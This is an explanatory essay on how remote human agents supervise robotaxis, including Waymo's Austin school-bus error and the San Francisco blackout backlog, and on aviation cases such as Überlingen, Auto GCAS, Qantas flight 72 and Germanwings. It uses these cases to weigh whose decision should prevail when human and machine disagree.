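This account comes from NTSB, which has not said why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an out-of-date picture. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's centres in the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden them. The agent may have found "No" plausible because four other drivers had just ignored the bus, but that is a guess.

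The car's ability to reject bad advice didn't help. Markey's office reasonably takes this as a reason to doubt the companies' claim, although the claim may be true in a narrower sense. In Waymo's example with the cyclist, the agent suggested a path and the car found something in the way. In Austin, the agent gave the car false information that removed its reason for waiting. Nothing was blocking its lane, so a check for obstacles would not have caught the mistake. The companies' letters describe rejecting unsafe manoeuvres in some detail, but they hardly discuss how a car would recognise a false statement about the law or a light.

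The error also illustrates when it is worth having a car ask a human agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars stop for 1,000 buses, of which 900 are boarding children and 100 are just parked. If the cars waited, they would break no law and would lose a few minutes behind the 100 parked buses. If they instead ask about each bus and the agents are right 99% of the time, the cars avoid 99 of those delays but illegally pass nine buses while children are boarding. Even at that accuracy, asking makes the children less safe, because the cars would otherwise have waited.

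The incident happened after Waymo's recall. Waymo had also declined the school authorities' request to suspend service by then, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall dealt with cars that stopped for a bus and then set off too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Waymo car in Austin did the same, but this time it was acting on what a human had told it, which new driving software alone might not prevent. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) explains that NHTSA's second inquiry is meant to determine what caused the incidents after the recall.

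The NTSB released a preliminary report on 3 March 2026 but has not yet finished its investigation. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation, so it may not appear before 2027.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

A human supervisor who always gave the right answer could still give it too late. Waymo treats its ratio of agents to cars as confidential, but its letter to Markey reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

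On a normal day this may be plenty. If each answer takes 30 seconds, an illustrative figure, 70 agents can give 8,400 answers an hour, enough for every car in the fleet to ask a question every 21 minutes. The trouble comes when many cars ask at once. If 1,000 cars send a question at the same moment, the agents answer 70 of them every 30 seconds:

1,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 14.3

The last cars wait through 14 rounds, or seven minutes, before an agent looks at their question. The average wait is more than three minutes. These figures assume that every agent is free and qualified for that type of question. If only half are, the last cars wait 14 minutes. A car that gets an answer at one junction may need another at the next.

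On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars also sometimes sent requests to human agents to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days.

According to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026), lights began to fail at about noon, and the cars coped without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

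Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports these stops as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, though one car could stop several times. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. In more than 96% of all 1,593 stops, the car later drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 by SFCTA's count.

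SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

The total amount of work doesn't explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If agents had spent 30 seconds on every crossing, 70 of them could have done the work in about 50 minutes. So the requests must have come in bunches, each must have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 agents were able to answer them. Waymo hasn't said which, and at a hearing in March 2026 it declined to tell the city when it would have more capacity.

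Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, but adding agents would not have fixed all of it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, somebody has to decide which car moves first, and an agent who handles one car's request at a time can't do that.

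The precaution of requiring human confirmation did harm. The cars could mostly handle dark signals, but every car that requested confirmation had to wait for the same small group of people. The power cut both created the difficult junctions and overwhelmed the people who were supposed to help with them.

Waymo has since reduced the number of questions rather than relying only on faster answers. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". People still decide whether there is a blackout and how the fleet should behave in it, but they do so once, with time to think, instead of car by car at dark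 junctions. However, a wrong decision now affects every car in the region.

### Approving a plan while the car is standing still

People supervise best when the vehicle has stopped, the problem is easy to see and they have information the software lacks. At Motional, the car comes to a safe stop, describes the situation and proposes a plan. An agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The car checks its surroundings again as it starts to move. May Mobility's agents approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its normal permitted behaviour.

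This arrangement gives the car and the human agent the tasks each can do. In Waymo's video, the car waited for the cyclist, then backed up to make room, and the agent proposed a way back onto the road once it was clear. The agent could take several seconds to study the scene because the car was responsible for catching any mistake about timing.

A remote human helped in another way after a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between two stopped cars outside a school, and an empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that she walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed it to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police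 came. No remote human could have braked in time, but a person had time to judge when it was safe to move the car afterwards, a judgement that Cruise's software got wrong in 2023.

Only the Santa Monica account comes from an independent investigator; the other examples come from companies describing their own products. Motional says that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss, but nobody can judge that record without knowing how many interactions there were.

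Agents can also fail by approving plans without checking them. If 98% of the plans are good, an agent who approves every one will be right 98% of the time and look excellent on an ordinary accuracy score. Airports face the same problem with staff who screen luggage, and some deal with it by adding images of fake weapons to real X-rays. A taxi company could similarly mix old recordings into the live queue, including some with plans that an attentive agent should reject, and count how many of those plans agents approve.

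Such tests will matter more as the cars improve. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions were about getting round unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, partly because the cars have become better at changing lanes. The company also uses plans that humans have reviewed as training data, so that the cars will need less help. Agents will then get fewer easy requests, and a larger share of their requests will be unusual. Bainbridge described the same change in control rooms in 1983, and her remedy still applies to agents who rarely get hard cases on the job and so have to practise on them elsewhere.

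## Who should prevail when human and machine disagree?

If a person and a machine can both control a vehicle, someone has to decide in advance whose choice takes effect when they disagree. Aviation offers the best evidence on this because investigators can reconstruct, second by second, what the crew and the computers each did. The aircraft systems described here are conventional automation, not learned models, so they are evidence of how different rules for disagreement turn out but not of how often a neural network is right.

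### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. One was a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots. Both had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS warns the crew and then issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command to climb or descend.

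A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), describes how little support he had. He was working alone at two screens because his colleague was resting. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a reduced mode that lacked the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

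| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev is just starting down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb; the instructor in charge replies that the controller is guiding them down |
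| 29 | The controller repeats the order, then describes the other aircraft as being on the wrong side |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller is dealing with a third aircraft and doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out too |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

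The controller had seen the Tupolev start descending and thought he had solved the problem. His radar display updated only every 12 seconds, so it didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

Either the controller or TCAS could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. The next table gives rough estimates of the vertical gap between the aircraft when their paths crossed, based on their descent rates. The controller had given the Boeing no new order, so for its crew, following him meant staying level.

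| | Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing follows TCAS and descends** | Collision | About 1,400 feet |
| **Boeing follows the controller and stays level** | About 1,100 feet | About 700 feet |

Only one of the four combinations was fatal. A common rule would have saved these 71 people, whether it always favoured the controller or the machine, but the crews had none. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. BFU blamed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS command, as well as the contradictory international rules and the management that had tolerated one-person night shifts for years.

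### Why crews now follow the machine

Two months after the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, sent governments a letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). It reminded them that ICAO's 1997 training guidance already told pilots to follow TCAS over a conflicting controller. Other ICAO documents left the choice to the captain. In October 2002 BFU recommended requiring pilots to obey TCAS, and they are now required to. Under CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of a European rule, pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller has ordered something else. Until the pilot reports that the conflict is over, the controller has no authority to change the aircraft's path and no responsibility for keeping it apart from others affected by the manoeuvre.

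Either rule would have prevented this collision, so the case for preferring TCAS depends on whether it is more reliable than a controller in the last half-minute. The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate by radio, so if one commands a climb, the other commands a descent. A controller has to speak to each crew in turn, may be busy on another frequency, and may not know what TCAS has commanded. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and a crew that spends ten of those seconds consulting the controller may no longer have time to get clear.

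Pilots also rarely know anything that would justify overruling a TCAS command. BFU accepts in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but adds that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees through the window may not be the one that triggered the command. Some crews have trusted their eyes anyway, and EASA issued a bulletin because crews could read certain manuals as permission to do so.

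The rule protects people only if nearly everyone obeys it. The Boeing's crew did what the rule now requires and still died. According to ICAO's training guidance, a crew that ignores a command leaves the other aircraft with less protection than if the crew's own aircraft had no TCAS, because the other aircraft's unit is limited to commands compatible with the ignored one. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse a command only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing stayed too close in altitude as they descended, so TCAS never reversed its commands.

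David Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes a similar conflict that ended without a collision. A controller told a Boeing 767 to climb immediately, just before its TCAS commanded a descent. The 767 climbed, and so did an Airbus A319 whose crew were following their own TCAS. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

Pilots may still decline a TCAS command that would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into a hill, but they may not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the command. Warnings of a stall, a sudden change in wind or approaching ground take priority over TCAS. CAA's *SERA.3201 General* also keeps the captain responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision. This is a little awkward, because the other rule mostly removes the captain's choice.

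### A fighter that pulls itself up

TCAS issues commands, but the pilot still has to move the controls. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further by flying the aircraft itself for a few seconds. It is designed to prevent fighter pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

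Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to approve the manoeuvre but can override it. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the system had begun to recover the aircraft by the time he came round.

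Taking over late is a clever way to handle disagreement between pilot and system. A pilot may have a good reason to dive towards the ground, so a system that stepped in early would often overrule a competent person. By the last possible moment, however, a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done it. Failing to pull up is therefore good evidence that the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the ground. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, lists activating only when necessary as one of the system's design requirements.

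Lockheed Martin gives the highest available count, crediting Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The company's page is undated and parts of it are several years old, so the true number may be higher. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count covers other types of aircraft. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes one such case, an F-22 whose pilot reportedly became disoriented in June 2020. Even the lower figure is strong evidence, because an unconscious pilot can't supervise the system.

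More air forces are adopting the system. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet. On 2 December 2026, the Israeli news site Walla reported that Lockheed Martin would supply an emergency takeover system for Israel's F-16s.

### Qantas flight 72

A machine that can take control can also do so in error. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian accident investigators (ATSB), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, more gently.

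The computers were reacting to false readings of the angle of attack, the measurement that also misled MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS relied on one sensor, whereas the A330 compared readings from three units. Normally, the computers used the average of the first two. If either of those readings differed sharply from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead of the new readings. This worked for a single false spike, but on flight 72 one unit produced several, and the computers couldn't handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

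The other two units were working normally throughout, so the aircraft had the correct information and its software failed to use it. Airbus later redesigned the calculation so that, according to the ATSB, false data from any one unit can no longer affect it.

Flight 72 shows the risk of machine authority, but giving the pilots a better override would hardly have helped, because nobody can notice a false command, understand it and cancel it in less than two seconds. The crew helped afterwards by diverting to the nearest suitable airport in case the aircraft pitched down again. The ATSB also found that this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Although 12 people were seriously injured, a rate that low doesn't justify removing the protection.

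### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the person in control of a Germanwings Airbus A320 was the danger. When the captain left the cockpit during the flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The captain tried to break down the door. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

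The automation followed his commands. An alarm warned of the approaching ground, but on an airliner that alarm can't take control. The cockpit door had been strengthened after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the person inside could refuse entry even to someone who knew the emergency code. The door's designers had assumed that the danger would come from the cabin. After the crash, EASA recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times.

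A system like Auto GCAS might have pulled the aircraft up, but the co-pilot could have used the override. Removing the override would have stopped him, and would also have left an honest pilot with no way to cancel a false activation. If all the resulting accidents are about equally bad, the override is worth keeping when

f × c > m + e

Here f is how often the machine wrongly takes over, c is the share of those cases in which a person would cancel in time, m is how often someone overrides the machine maliciously, and e is how often someone overrides it by mistake.

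On Flight 72, c was close to zero because the false command was so brief. The 737 MAX crews had minutes to respond, so c should have been high, but MCAS kept reactivating. At Überlingen, the loss came from e, because an honest and experienced pilot overruled a correct command. Germanwings is an example of m. These events are so rare that nobody can estimate all four numbers well for airliners. Still, the comparison shows that an override isn't automatically the cautious choice, and that improving the machine, which lowers f, weakens the case for having one.

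### What should settle a disagreement

The time available is the easiest relevant condition to apply. With 30 seconds or less, the party that can act immediately should usually prevail, and in aviation that is often the machine. With ten minutes, a person can consult others and look for the cause.

Speed and quality of information can favour different sides. TCAS should prevail over the pilot because it measures the other aircraft's height and coordinates the response, while the pilot may see only a light in the dark. On flight 72, the machine reacted quickly but wrongly. A designer should therefore let a machine overrule people only when its readings agree with each other, and a person should prevail when they know something that no sensor measures, such as that a burst pipe has undermined the road ahead.

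When neither the human nor the machine is clearly better informed, and one choice can be undone while the other may kill someone, the reversible choice should take effect until they resolve the disagreement. For example, if they disagree about whether departing risks a collision, the vehicle should wait, since waiting only delays the trip.

The risk of malice is a reason not to give anyone sole authority over a dangerous action. This applies to machines too, because a hacker who forges a machine's inputs gains the machine's authority. Requiring two parties to agree makes sabotage harder, provided that one person can't control both.

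Sometimes one action is safe whether the human or the machine is right, so nobody needs to work out which one is. A stationary car usually has such an option because it can wait, but pilots seldom do because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

### A robotaxi told to go

The Waymo car in Austin had stopped for a school bus but set off when a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Setting off could have killed a child. Waiting would have delayed the car by a few minutes if the agent had been right, but it was safe either way, and there was plenty of time.

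Under a simple rule for this case, either the car or the human may stop the car, but both must agree before it goes. The agent's "No" would then have counted only as the human's agreement, and the car should have refused to go because the bus's stop arms were still out. The rule would also limit what a hacker could do from the remote desk, since forged permission alone couldn't send a car past a bus.

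The car's agreement has to rest on its own evidence. If the software simply adopts the agent's answer, one person is in effect supplying both agreements. The car needs a separate test, such as whether the red lights have gone out and the stop arms have folded. If the result is unclear, the car must wait, even when a human sounds certain.

In the earlier invented example, cars stopped for 1,000 buses, of which 900 were boarding and 100 were just parked. The agents were right 99% of the time, so the cars illegally passed nine boarding buses. Suppose the car must also agree before it passes, and its own test wrongly clears 2% of boarding buses. If the two err independently, both will be wrong about one boarding bus in 5,000, and the expected number of illegal passes falls from nine to about 0.2. The real improvement would be smaller, because the agent uses the car's own cameras and the same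 glare could mislead both.

### What waiting costs

The rule would also make some cars wait unnecessarily. If the car's test correctly classifies only 60 of the 100 parked buses as parked, about 41 cars stay stuck behind them, compared with one when the agent decides alone. Suppose each of the 40 extra waits lasts four minutes and holds up five other vehicles. The rule would then add 16 vehicle-hours of delay and prevent about nine illegal passes, which is nearly two vehicle-hours per pass prevented.

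The national figures suggest at most about one death per 12 million illegal passes. At that average risk, the rule would cause more than 20 million vehicle-hours of delay for every life it saved, which is hard to justify on deaths alone. Its supporters have to argue that passing a bus while children are boarding is much more dangerous than the average violation, or that a company may not trade a child's legal protection for shorter journeys. Both arguments are reasonable. Developers can also reduce the delay by improving the car's test. If the test recognised 95 of the parked buses, only about five extra cars would have to wait.

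The rule does more harm where waiting isn't safe. If a company required both the car and a human to agree before the car proceeded through every dark traffic light, its cars could block junctions in any large power cut, as Waymo's did in San Francisco. Once engineers have shown that the cars can handle such junctions by themselves, requiring a human to agree mostly adds delay.

Waiting is also dangerous on a railway crossing, beside a burning bus or in front of an ambulance. In these places no choice is safe both if the human is right and if the machine is right, so whoever has the better information should decide, and that is often a firefighter or police officer at the scene. If an officer orders the taxi to move, it should go even if it is unsure about a traffic rule, unless its sensors detect somebody in its path.

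On an ordinary street, the company still needs a way to end a deadlock. Asking the same agent again would usually get the same answer. After a set time, perhaps two minutes, the question could go to a second agent who doesn't know what the first one said. It could instead go to the bus driver or the school district's dispatcher, who can find out whether the bus is boarding without relying on the taxi's cameras. If they can't settle it, the taxi could turn round and take another street, which doesn't require agreement about the bus.
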